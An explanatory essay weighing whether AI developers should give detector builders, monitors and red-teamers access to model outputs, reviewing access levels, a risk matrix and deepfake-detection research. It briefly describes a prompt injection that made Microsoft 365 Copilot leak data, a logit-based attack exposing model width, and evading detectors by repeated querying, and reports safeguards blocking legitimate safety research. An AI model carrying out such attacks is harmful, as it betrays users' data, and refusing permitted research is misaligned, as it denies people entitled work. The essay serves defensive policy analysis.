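# Should AI developers have to give outside defenders access to their models' outputs?

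## What outside defenders ask for, and how risky each kind of access is

A small number of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies mostly sell the use of a model through a chat page or an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send prompts and receive answers. They withhold the weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model), the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers, versions with fewer safeguards, and unreleased models.

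People outside those companies, at universities, nonprofits, security firms and start-ups, build tools to counter the harms of AI, and much of their work depends on material that only the developers hold. The dispute over whether developers should have to share it is mostly about output access, which covers what a model produces, including final answers, images and recordings, refusals, the probabilities behind each word, and raw reasoning. Some defenders also want to see or change the inside of the model, which is a much bigger request.

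Some of these defenders build detectors, which estimate whether AI made a text, image, recording or video. GPTZero, a company whose software teachers run on student essays, needs writing from each new model because a detector trained only on older models' writing may miss it. Others build monitors, which check what an AI system writes or does and flag dangerous behaviour. Transluce, a nonprofit lab, makes Docent, which searches long records of AI agents at work for things a human should look at.

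Red-teamers attack a system to find its flaws and report them. In early 2025, researchers at Aim Security Labs found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak private data to an outside server. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, use the case to show how an attacker can bypass a model's safety controls without touching the model.

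### Collecting outputs, studying the model, putting it to work

Why a defender wants access matters as much as which tool they build. Someone building a detector wants many samples of model output, with a reliable record of which model produced them, to train and test the detector. A red-teamer wants to study the model itself. Nearly all defenders would also like to have the model do some of their work, such as writing code, reading transcripts and looking for bugs.

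Cleo Nardo's *Model access for third-parties* (2026), a July blog post that drew a long argument in its comments, is about access to models for labour. Nardo worries about a "model access gap", in which a developer's own staff work with a model that outside researchers, auditors and tool builders can't get. Nardo ranks five possible causes, starting with the worst. The company might never release its best model, or release it months late. It might make the model refuse requests from outsiders that it would accept from staff, charge more than outsiders can afford or cap their use, or keep fine-tuning (further training on a chosen task) for itself.

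The case for urgency depends on a forecast that AI's boost to the pace of research will grow faster than exponentially, so that a fixed delay leaves outsiders further behind each year. Nardo borrows figures from the AI Futures model, a forecast of AI progress. In June 2028, the best internal model multiplies the pace of software research by 2.8, while people three months behind get a multiplier of about 2. By February 2029, the multiplier is 84 for insiders, 9 for outsiders three months behind, and 3.3 for those six months behind. Under exponential growth, the ratio between insiders and outsiders would stay constant. Nardo concedes that the figures probably overstate the gap, since outsiders do a lot of work that AI speeds up less than it does software.

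One commenter agreed with the post but distinguished between using AI to do work and studying the AI itself. People who study a model have a much greater need to fine-tune it, see its internals, and write the start of its reply and have the model continue it. The commenter thought this kind of access was about as important as access for doing work.

A defender who wants a model's labour can often use a rival company's model, or an older one, and lose some speed. But a defender who needs to recognise one particular model's writing, or find out whether that model deceives its users, has no such substitute. Defenders therefore have a stronger claim to get samples of a model's output or to study the model than to get its labour cheaply or early, even though the claim to labour may involve far more money.

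The comments also gave some evidence against Nardo's guess that safeguards would cause outsiders little trouble. A commenter who works on controlling untrustworthy AI systems said cyber safeguards had recently been a huge issue for that work. Another, who does strategy research, reported fairly frequent blocks while only reviewing documents, and a third had given up using Anthropic's Claude Fable for work on how small models learn. A fourth did similar work with neutral wording and had no trouble. These are anecdotes from a few weeks in the summer of 2026, but they come from the sort of people who build monitors and tests. They show that "public" access to a model can be more restricted for safety researchers than for other users, such as accountants.

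### Black box, grey box, white box

People in the field classify access by how much of a model's internals an outsider can see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed version. With black-box access, an outsider can send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals and the ability to fine-tune the model on the outsider's own data. White-box access is full access. The outsider can see activations (the intermediate values the model computes before it answers) and gradients (which show how a change to the weights would change the result), and can train the model with an objective they choose.

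A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. For each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and selects one token. A black-box tester sees only the selected tokens. If a model starts a certain dangerous reply once in ten thousand tries, a black-box tester will need about ten thousand samples to see it once, whereas a tester who can read the probabilities can calculate that rate directly.

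The same scores can also reveal the model's width, which developers like to keep secret. A model computes its scores by multiplying an internal list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the width, by a table that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Since *d* is far smaller than the vocabulary, every set of scores lies in a space of only *d* dimensions. An attacker who collects rather more than *d* sets can therefore find *d* by counting how many are independent of one another. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues carried out this kind of attack on commercial models in 2024, and Charnock and colleagues cite it as the standard example of how grey-box access leaks design details.

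They then combine depth of access, information about the model and time to work into three levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. Even AL1 includes the raw reasoning, a version of the model not trained to refuse harmful requests, the option to turn off the safety filters, and at least 20 business days to work, a figure from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. An ordinary customer gets very little of that. Evaluators haven't always got all of it either. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues judged AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers. For AL3, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

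Whether defenders need the deeper levels of access depends heavily on the work, according to researchers interviewed for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023). The paper draws on 12 interviews and a review of 66 AI safety papers. Industry authors had inside access to the model in 26 of their 37 papers, while academics had it in one of their 18. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that a lack of access often determined whether a project happened at all. One said their lab had dropped whole projects in favour of others that avoided the problem.

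Basic querying was enough for much useful work on testing how a model behaves, provided it could run automatically and somebody paid for it. Alignment research, which tries to make models act as their users and makers intend, relied on fine-tuning. Robustness research, which tests how a model handles odd or hostile inputs, needed fine-tuning and gradients. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, needed nearly full access ("You'd need everything," one interviewee said).

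Eight of the twelve complained that they didn't know what they were testing, a problem that is easier to fix. One author had attributed a model's behaviour to a training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and learned after publication that the developer hadn't used it on that model. So Bucknall and Trager put information about the model high on the list when they sketched a "research API" for trusted researchers. They also asked for logits and a choice of sampling rules, continued access to old versions after new ones come out, fine-tuning, and families of models that differ in one respect, such as size.

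Their evidence has gaps that matter here. They covered four fields that study models, none of which focuses on gathering outputs to build detectors. Their types of access also omit raw reasoning, because models that reason at length before answering arrived later.

### How RUSI rates the risks

Hurel and colleagues at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London, have made the most systematic attempt to identify what could go wrong. Their Access–Risk Matrix maps kinds of access against kinds of harm. To develop it, they held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including evaluators, red-teamers, security specialists and staff of frontier developers. Google supported the project.

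Model theft means getting a working copy of a model, by taking its weights or by distillation, which is training another model on the original's outputs. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how a developer built its model to build a similar one. Model manipulation means altering the model itself, for instance by planting a hidden trigger, whereas a jailbreak tricks an unaltered model into ignoring its safety training. Access persistence means that access stays open after the permission for it has expired. Weaponisation means using the model to do real harm, and the other harms can lead to it.

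A "high" rating means that the kind of access is a main route to the harm, which would be much more difficult without it. "Medium" means that access makes the harm meaningfully easier, and "low" that it contributes little or indirectly. The ratings for querying a model, reading its internals and changing its internals come out like this:

| Risk | Querying | Reading internals | Changing internals |
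|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | n/a |
| Model manipulation | n/a | n/a | High |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | Medium | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Medium | n/a | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that write access to a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access, and that querying the model and access to evaluation data and results are the least risky.

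The one "high" in the querying column looks worse than it is. People jailbreak models by typing prompts, so querying is bound to be the main route, but every paying customer already has it. One more account, for a researcher the company can identify, adds almost no danger. The ratings describe the risk of each kind of access in itself, but the question of duty depends on how much risk a defender's access adds to what the public can already do. For ordinary outputs that is probably very little, except when a defender collects millions of answers and might be secretly copying the model.

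The verdict is less certain for the outputs that developers guard most closely. The matrix groups final answers, refusals, logits and raw reasoning in a single row, so raw reasoning has no separate rating. Specialists also disagree about which level it belongs in. Charnock and colleagues put it in AL1, but Hurel and colleagues, who borrowed their three levels, moved it up to AL2 with the logits.

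Hurel and colleagues call their ratings "merely indicative rather than conclusive", say that some of the threats are hypothetical, and ask others to correct the matrix as evidence comes in. The number of access types also varies within the paper, from six in the summary to seven in a later chapter, while the matrix has eight rows. Google's support is a reason for some care, although a developer would more naturally have an interest in overstating the risk of access than in understating it.

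Few of their real-world examples involve outsiders who abused access they were given for evaluation. The closest is from February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Researchers who could only query the model would not have been able to leak its weights.

The paper also lists controls for each risk, most of which are ordinary security practice. A developer can guard against theft by keeping the weights inside a sealed computing environment, logging sessions and screening the evaluators' staff. Credentials can expire automatically. Contracts can require evaluators to destroy data afterwards and to report a dangerous capability within a set number of hours, and can protect good-faith researchers from liability. The developer is responsible for the technical controls, while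 both sides share responsibility for nearly all the procedural and contractual ones.

As a control, a strict ban on "distillation-style" logging of data suits evaluators much better than it suits the makers of detectors. Training a detector requires gathering and storing a great many outputs, which can look to the developer exactly like the early stages of copying the model. Hurel and colleagues wrote for evaluators, so they had no reason to address this conflict, but anybody who wants to apply their controls to detectors will have to.

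### What developers offer now

Anthropic and OpenAI both give API credits to outside researchers. As of May 2026, according to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, successful applicants get $1,000 in credit, and more in rare cases. They must work on safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers a priority, and the credit covers standard models only. Anthropic reviews applications once a month, sometimes receives thousands in a single week, and gives no reasons when it turns people down. In August 2026, OpenAI described its programme as offering up to $1,000 in credit, valid for a year on any publicly available model, with applications reviewed every three months. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* requires applicants to have a tie to an academic institution or other research organisation, or to a nonprofit that does research, so a company that sells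 a detector might well be ineligible.

These are discounts on something anyone can buy. They help a graduate student run a larger experiment, which addresses one of the complaints Bucknall and Trager heard but not the others.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic exempts credit holders from its usage policy, so a red-teamer who tests whether a model will help with something forbidden risks losing their account. OpenAI tells people in that position to appeal through its help centre. Anthropic points them to a bug bounty that pays people who find jailbreaks, and to an internal approval process that only an Anthropic employee can start, on behalf of a close collaborator.

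AI developers have offered more to scientists who use AI as a tool for other research than to safety researchers. Anthropic's AI for Science programme offered up to $20,000 in credits, twenty times the usual grant for safety research, according to UBC's *Anthropic's AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025). In July 2026 OpenAI announced free access to its most advanced models through 2027 for 100,000 academics, an offer aimed at scientists and mathematicians, as Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reported. The closest equivalent for safety work is an OpenAI fellowship that runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and provides a stipend, model access and technical support. Its subjects include overseeing AI agents and preventing misuse, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026).

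Deeper access has come in two other ways. Some developers publish their models' weights, which gives everyone white-box access. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) listed Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai as doing so with their frontier models in November 2025, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had published only the weights of less capable ones. Anthropic had published none, according to the same comparison, but in 2024 it gave employee-level access to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an outside safety organisation. Open weights help people who study models in general, but they are less useful to someone who has to recognise a closed model's output.

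### What "owe" could mean, and the arguments

People who say that developers owe defenders access may mean any of four kinds of obligation, which differ in what happens when a developer refuses. A moral duty would bind a company even if it had signed nothing, but outsiders could enforce it only by argument and embarrassment. A company that breaks a public pledge, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, which include outside evaluation, mainly damages its reputation. A contract lets a named partner go to court to enforce the agreed terms. A statute binds developers whether or not they agree to it, and a regulator enforces it. The EU's AI Act is the main example so far. The credit programmes involve none of these obligations until Anthropic or OpenAI accepts an applicant, and Anthropic reserves the right to reject anyone for any reason.

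Most of the arguments concern the moral duty, and whether it's strong enough to justify turning it into one of the others.

The simplest argument for requiring access is that the developer created the hazard. Nobody would need a detector for a model's fake recordings if the developer hadn't built and sold the model, so the developer should bear some of the burden of protecting people from them. The reply is that somebody else usually makes the fakes, so it is hard to determine the developer's share of the blame.

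Another argument is that only the developer holds the material. Most people think that someone who can prevent harm with little sacrifice has some obligation to do so when nobody else can. This argument is strong for samples and raw reasoning but weak for labour, which rival companies also sell.

A good detector or monitor protects many people who never pay for it, so its maker earns less than the tool is worth to society and builds less of it than would be useful. Free or cheap access is a subsidy that corrects part of this shortfall, but the shortfall alone is not a reason to make developers pay for the subsidy instead of taxpayers.

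Developers at least partly accept the last argument, that companies miss things when they test their own products. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots among the company's reasons for inviting outside assessors. That reason supports access for evaluators and red-teamers much more directly than access for people who make detectors.

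Developers object most strongly to the risk of copying. Competitors need outputs to distill a model, and a company can't easily tell a defender who collects a million answers from a rival who does the same. The strength of this objection depends on which outputs the defender gets and how many it needs.

Leaks are a separate risk, because even an honest defender can lose material through theft or carelessness, as the LLaMA case shows. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Leaked internals are much more dangerous than leaked outputs, so the risk of leaks is a better reason to refuse access to weights than to samples.

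Providing access also takes money and staff time. Somebody has to vet applicants, write agreements, watch the sessions and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues note that the people with the right experience may already be busy. A company that gets thousands of applications in a week could not meet an open-ended duty to give access to everyone who calls themselves a defender.

One complaint is that when a developer can't serve every defender, a private company decides which ones get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) made this point about security firms. Anthropic's exemption for its employees' close collaborators raises the same problem on a small scale, because a researcher whom nobody at the company knows has no way to ask for it. But the objection is to letting developers pick their own critics, and a published rule about who qualifies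 would answer a good part of it.

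## Samples for the makers of deepfake and AI-text detectors

Detector builders mostly want model outputs, which Hurel and colleagues rate among the least risky things to share. Whether developers should have to provide them depends on how much samples improve a detector, whether builders can get them elsewhere, and whether a detector made by the developer would work better.

### How a detector learns, and why new generators escape it

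A typical image detector is a neural network that gives each picture a score between 0 and 1. Its builder collects real and generated images and shows them to the network in small batches. If the score is *s*, the penalty is −log *s* for a generated image and −log(1 − *s*) for a real one, so a wrong score near 0 or 1 is penalized far more than a wrong score near 0.5. After each batch, the training program adjusts the network's weights to lower the penalty. After training, the builder chooses a threshold, usually 0.5, and the detector flags every image that scores above it as generated.

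The network learns whatever separates the fake images from the real ones, without being told what to look for. That might be a faint regular pattern that a generator leaves when it enlarges a small internal picture to full size. It might also be an accidental difference. If all the fakes are PNG files and all the real photographs are JPEGs, the network can do very well by learning the file format. A new generator may leave none of the traces the detector learned, in which case its images score low and pass as real.

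Some text detectors learn in the same way. Others run a passage through a language model and measure how predictable each word is, because machine text tends to favour likely words. These don't need a large set of generated text, as Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues (2026) explain in *DetectZoo*, a toolkit of 61 detectors for text, images and audio. DetectGPT, a well-known example, makes small changes to a passage *x* and computes log *p*(*x*) minus the average log *p* of the altered versions. A large difference suggests machine writing, since almost any small change to a model's own text tends to make it less likely.

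The ideal *p* comes from the model that wrote the passage, so builders who can't get a closed model's probabilities have to substitute another model's. For this kind of detector, token probabilities could be more useful than samples, but they are also the outputs that reveal a model's width.

### What happens on real deepfakes

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on media that people were sharing. They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 2024. Most of it came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free media-checking service popular with journalists, or from posts on X that other users had flagged as possibly manipulated. Seven people labelled it by tracing original sources and looking for signs of AI. The team's leader rechecked a tenth of the labels and disagreed about whether an item was real or fake in at most 2.1% of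 cases.

They ran three open-source detectors on each medium and measured AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real item. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The nine detectors had scored between 0.87 and 1.00 on the test sets from their original papers. On the new material, the best scored 0.63 and most were close to 0.5.

The new material differed from the old test sets in language, compression and subject as well as generators, so unfamiliar generators can't be assumed to explain the whole drop. In a comparison that comes closer to isolating the generators' effect, two video detectors were on average 21.3% less accurate on clips that appeared to come from diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise step by step. After further training on 60% of the collection, which included other diffusion clips, the gap shrank to 5.4%.

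That extra training brought the best open-source video detector to 75% accuracy and the best audio detector to 86%, compared with 78% and 89% for the best commercial products. Chandra and colleagues suggest that the commercial firms' advantage may come mainly from their training data. The image results support this explanation less well, since the best retrained detector reached 69%, against 82% for the best commercial one. Chandra and colleagues attribute this gap to the small number of images available for retraining. The audio comparison favours the commercial detectors, because the labellers sometimes used commercial detectors to help settle doubtful recordings.

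Even after retraining on more samples, audio detectors were about 18% less accurate when there was background music, which people who make voice fakes often add.

Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest with a $1 million prize that ended in 2020, gave contestants training videos that the company had filmed and altered itself. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) reports that the entry that came first on Facebook's own videos, with about 83% accuracy, fell to about 57% and 905th place on videos from the platform's users. The best entry on user videos reached only about 65%. So even a large, clean set of samples from a company can leave detectors badly prepared for what people post.

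### Does a detector need samples from every generator?

Training a detector on many generators can help it recognize images from generators it has not seen. Park and Owens (2024), in *Community Forensics*, downloaded thousands of open image generators and trained detectors on the output of between 3 and 3,333 of them. They kept the total at 100,000 images, so any improvement had to come from variety, and repeated each step with ten random selections of generators. Performance rose steadily and began to flatten at about 1,000 generators. The training generators were all diffusion models of one broad type, yet the detectors also got better at spotting images from older designs.

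They also compared 1,000 randomly chosen generators with the 10 most popular ones. Training on the wider selection worked better at every training-set size, and the gains levelled off at roughly 27,000 images, or about 27 per generator in the wider set. Their best detector, trained on the full collection, was right 89.2% of the time on images from 21 generators not used in its training, including 11 commercial ones.

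The detector worked fairly well without samples from the generators it was tested on, which weakens the claim that detectors can't work without the developers' help. But Park and Owens thought the error rate was too high for many critical uses, and the commercial generators in their study date from 2024 or earlier.

*Fleet* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Treasure, the broadest recent benchmark that includes closed generators. It has about 360,000 images from 64 generators, 20 of them closed commercial products. The five detectors tested without new samples caught between 71% and 77% of the fakes on average, but that average covers many old generators. One detector caught only 0.12% of the images from Google's Nano Banana Pro.

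*REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) suggests that closed generators are not harder to detect just because they are closed. The researchers trained detectors on open generators only and kept nine proprietary ones for the hardest part of the test. In that part, the average AUC was 0.744 on the proprietary generators and 0.754 on the open ones. Google's closed Imagen 4 Ultra was fairly easy to detect, while the open Kandinsky 5 and Z-Image-Turbo were hard for most detectors to catch. Closed weights do limit who can make samples, since anyone with the hardware can run Kandinsky 5 as often as they like but needs Google's permission to use Imagen.

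The newest results look both better and worse, depending on the measure. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, by Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (November 2026), reported an average AUC of 0.974 on 14 generators its detector had not been trained on. But on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, the twelve detector versions it compared were between 48.6% and 76.4% accurate.

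Those figures are compatible because AUC ignores the threshold. A detector can score nearly every fake above nearly every real photograph and still miss most fakes if the fakes score 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5. Gushchin and colleagues found a detector with an AUC of about 0.92 on one generator that caught only 35% of that generator's images at the default setting. When the threshold is the problem, the builder needs only enough samples from the new generator to choose a better one.

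### A few hundred images go a long way

Wang and colleagues designed a detector, Fleet, to learn from very few samples. They first trained it on 144,000 images built around two old generators. They then gave it one, five or ten images for each generator in Treasure, along with a stock of older images to keep it from losing what it had learned. It caught 76.08% of the fakes with one image, 84.23% with five and 88.21% with ten. For Doubao Seedream 4.0, a Chinese commercial generator, ten images raised the share caught from 20.4% to 73.1%.

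A smaller experiment added five generators to a detector's training, one after another. The detector's accuracy on GPT-4o images rose from 71.6% to 88.1% when it trained on samples from GPT-4o, and then to 91.0% after it trained on two later generators. It kept nearly all its accuracy on the original material.

Pantsios, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection*, compared samples from generators with images that a detector's builder can find for free. They produced up to 305 images with each of 19 recent generators. They also wrote software that extracted 2,884 images from fact-checking articles, all of which the fact-checkers had identified as AI-made. One existing detector was 71.7% accurate on images from the 19 generators. Training on the fact-checkers' images raised that to 78.6%, and training on the generators'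 images raised it to 91.2%.

However, training on generator samples lowered accuracy on two of the test sets collected from the internet, by 3.7 and 2.5 points, apparently because the detector had specialised in clean generator output. Using both kinds of image gave the best overall balance. The results for single generators are less reliable, since most are based on 31 test images. The 25.8-point gain reported for Google's Imagen 4 amounts to eight more images classified correctly.

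The choice of samples matters as well as the number. The framework in *LiteUpdate* (2025) picks representative images from a new generator, and a detector trained on 1,000 of them did about as well as one trained on 5,000 picked at random. People also increasingly use AI to alter existing photographs, which samples of pictures made from scratch don't cover. The test set in *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore includes images that GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2 rebuilt from a reference picture or edited in one place.

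These numbers weaken the objection about copying, at least for images, because a few hundred well-chosen pictures would be of little help to anyone trying to copy a modern image generator. The experiments don't settle how many samples a text or voice detector needs.

### A million images

The value of samples also depends on how common fakes are. Suppose a platform checks a million images, of which 10,000 (1%) are fakes and 990,000 are real. Assume also that the fakes come from the same mix of generators as Treasure and that the error rates Wang and colleagues measured carry over to the platform. Fleet wrongly flagged 2.10% of real images with one sample per generator and 2.95% with ten. PLM, the best of the detectors that got no new samples, wrongly flagged 0.20% and caught 76.56% of the fakes.

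| Detector | Fakes caught | Fakes missed | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM, no new samples | 7,656 | 2,344 | 1,980 | 79% |
| Fleet, 1 sample per generator | 7,608 | 2,392 | 20,790 | 27% |
| Fleet, 10 samples per generator | 8,821 | 1,179 | 29,205 | 23% |

With nine more samples from each generator, Fleet catches 1,213 more fakes but raises 8,415 more false alarms. That is a bad trade for a platform that removes images automatically, which would do better with PLM at these settings.

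A fact-checking desk should see a higher share of fakes, because people send it things that already look suspicious. If half of the million images are fakes (again an assumption), the detector catches 60,650 more fakes with the extra samples and raises 4,250 more false alarms, and nearly 97% of its flags are correct. The additional catches equal the additional false alarms when the share of fakes, *f*, satisfies 0.1213*f* = 0.0085(1 − *f*), which gives about 6.5%.

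The table slightly understates how much samples help. A builder can raise Fleet's threshold to reduce false alarms. Average precision, which doesn't depend on a single threshold, rose from 92.69% to 95.66% with the additional samples. Averaging over 64 generators also hides the cases where samples help most. If all 10,000 fakes came from Seedream 4.0, perhaps because it had just become popular, ten samples would raise the number caught from 2,040 to 7,310.

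### How developers have supplied samples

In May 2019, OpenAI published a large dataset of GPT-2's output for detector builders. It had announced the text generator that February but withheld the largest version for fear of misuse. For each of the model's four sizes, the dataset contained 250,000 texts generated by plain random sampling and 250,000 generated by choosing only among the 40 most likely tokens at each step. It also included 250,000 human-written web documents for comparison. In November, OpenAI released the largest version's weights and a detector that it said caught about 95% of that version's text. Ebrahimi and colleagues still include two versions of this detector in their toolkit.

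Detector builders had samples from the largest GPT-2 model about six months before the public had the model itself, when OpenAI still considered it too risky to release. Whether or not OpenAI was right about the risk, the episode shows that a developer can share samples without releasing the weights, which matters for the question of duty.

In January of the same year, Google gave participants in ASVspoof 2019, a contest for detectors of fake speech, thousands of phrases spoken by 68 synthetic voices from its own speech models. In September, Google and its sister company Jigsaw released about 3,000 deepfake videos based on footage of 28 paid actors. Google had made the videos with publicly available methods, so it mainly contributed money and labour rather than something only it had.

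Old samples lose much of their value. The three audio detectors that Chandra and colleagues tested had scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on data from ASVspoof 2019, but they scored between 0.43 and 0.58 on audio from 2024. To keep detectors useful, a developer would have to supply new samples with each important new generator.

Some developers now supply detection firms with samples through private partnerships. Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, works with the voice-generation companies ElevenLabs and Respeecher. Regan, an executive at Reality Defender, writes in *Why Reality Defender Partners with Generative AI Companies* that the most valuable part is studying models before their public release, but gives no figures for how much this early access improves detection. Regan also calls the resulting protection "future-proof", which is a strong claim given how poorly the audio detectors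 of 2019 fared.

Still, the arrangement makes sense. If a detector needs weeks of work after each release, fakes from the new generator pass unnoticed during that time, and early samples would close that gap. But nobody outside the deal benefits unless they buy the detector. A university lab or a rival start-up has to wait for the release, and the voice company decides who gets samples early.

After a model is released, detector builders can often buy samples of its output. Pantsios and colleagues got most of their images from fal.ai, a service that sells access to many generators. At an assumed ten cents an image, all 5,439 would have cost about $544. They got fewer images from some models, including Midjourney v7 and Adobe's Firefly Image 5, because of access limits. Voice and video samples cost more. Terms of use that forbid training on outputs can also make builders unsure whether they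 may use the samples they buy.

The last section's argument that only the developer holds the material is weaker than it looks for ordinary samples. Once a generator is on sale, others can produce samples too, and what the developer can add is permission, a reliable record of which version and settings produced each sample, and enough variety to cover different languages and kinds of editing. Before release, only the developer can supply samples, so the case for a duty is strongest then. A modest set provided a few weeks before launch would meet most of the need.

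### Checkers that developers make themselves

A developer could instead keep its samples private and offer its own detector, for which it has unlimited training material. It can also build the generator to add a watermark, a slight pattern in the pixels, sound or choice of words that people don't notice but a matching program can read.

In May 2024 OpenAI invited researchers to test a classifier for images from its DALL·E 3 generator. OpenAI reported that the classifier recognised about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged less than 0.5% of images not made by AI. It flagged only about 5% to 10% of images from other companies' generators.

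Google marks images, audio, video and text from its models with a watermark called SynthID. In May 2025, it announced SynthID Detector, a website where people can upload a file and check it for the watermark, and invited journalists and researchers to join a waiting list. In November 2025, Google added a SynthID check for images to its Gemini app, which anyone can use.

California has made this kind of checker a legal requirement. Its AI Transparency Act covers companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users. They must offer a free public tool for checking whether their own system made or altered an image, video or audio recording, and they must put hidden marks in what the system produces. The law doesn't cover text. Lawmakers first set it to start in January 2026, but an October 2025 amendment delayed it to 2 August 2026. A violation can cost $5,000 a day.

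Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is wider in one way, since it includes text. It requires the makers of generators to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable form and make it detectable, as far as technically feasible. The duty applies from 2 August 2026. For generators already on the market by then, the European Commission proposed a delay until February 2027, but in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states settled on 2 December 2026. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Its first draft, from December 2025, asked signatories to provide a free detector or an interface through which outsiders can check content.

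A stricter rule would forbid a company to release a generator to the public until it had demonstrated a reliable detector for the output. Such a rule is attractive partly because it would let the company choose the method. The company could use a watermark, a trained classifier or a private log of everything the generator has produced, which the detector would search like a plagiarism checker. The rule would also put the cost on the company that created the problem. But regulators would have to decide how many errors a "reliable" detector could make, and keep revising that limit as evaders improve. They would also have little control over an open generator once thousands of people had copied and modified it.

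Neither the California law nor Article 50 requires developers to give samples to outside makers of detectors. Both rely mainly on marking content and on tools that check for the marks. This is probably the better approach for content from a large company's current product, because a program can find a known watermark more easily than unknown traces.

If SynthID Detector finds no mark in a picture, the picture may be a real photograph, or it may come from another company's generator, an open one, or a Google model whose mark somebody has removed. A journalist checking whether a picture is real would have to ask every developer and still couldn't rule out generators that have no checker.

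Combining the checkers helps, but their false positives add up. Suppose ten developers each offer a classifier that wrongly flags 0.5% of real photographs, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one flags a given real photograph is then 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%. Watermark checkers should produce fewer false positives, since an unmarked photograph is unlikely to contain the pattern by chance.

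People usually want to know whether any AI made something, and an outside builder with samples from many generators can try to build a detector that answers that. Park and Owens's results suggest that the variety itself makes the detector better on generators missing from the samples. Outsiders can also test whether a developer's checker is as accurate as the company says.

Outside defenders may also know more about the places where fakes do harm. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, runs a service that puts journalists and activists in touch with forensic experts. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) reports that many of the service's cases involve poor recordings. A video that supposedly showed the Philippine president taking cocaine was too degraded for detection tools to be useful, and loud music hid the evidence in a recording attributed to the president of Georgia. Tools also do badly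 where their training data lacks local languages, accents and public figures.

A voice company could help by supplying synthetic speech in Georgian or Tagalog, but someone building a detector would still need real recordings from Georgia or the Philippines, sent through the messaging apps that people there use. Building the detector is a job for outsiders, and the developer's samples are one part of what they need.

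### The detection dilemma

The more people can use a detector, the easier it becomes to get around, a problem Leibowicz and colleagues call the detection dilemma. They developed the idea with ten people from newsrooms, technology companies, research and human rights work. The dilemma bears on who should get access to what.

Publishing a trained detector exposes it most. Someone who has a copy can keep altering a fake until it passes, or train a new generator to fool it. Letting the public send files to a detector is nearly as bad. If it catches 99.9% of fakes, and each slightly altered copy of a fake has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through, an attacker needs about 1,000 attempts on average, which a program can make in an afternoon. Publishing the design without the trained weights reveals less, because an imitator needs data and computing power to rebuild the detector.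 Limiting the service to vetted users reveals even less, and keeping the detector secret reveals the least.

Leibowicz and colleagues want "goldilocks exposure", in which a few trusted organisations hold the strongest detectors while newsrooms and civil society groups use weaker ones through accounts with query limits. They don't recommend secrecy, because if nobody shares detectors, most defenders never get good ones and research slows down. Unless somebody pays for the accounts and for training their users, poorer countries will end up with no useful detectors.

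By this reasoning, the free public checkers in California's law are rather vulnerable to evasion. Anyone who wants to strip a watermark can alter a file and check it again until the checker no longer detects the mark. The law lets companies restrict access when they can show a risk to their system's security or integrity, which may help with heavy automated use. Even if a determined propagandist can evade a checker, it will still detect AI content from the many people who don't try to hide it.

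Samples are different, because an evader can't learn from them where any particular detector fails. Someone who wants to pass off a generator's pictures as real usually has that generator already and can make as many samples as they like. Wider sharing may even make evasion harder, because detectors trained separately have somewhat different blind spots, and a fake then has to get past several detectors.

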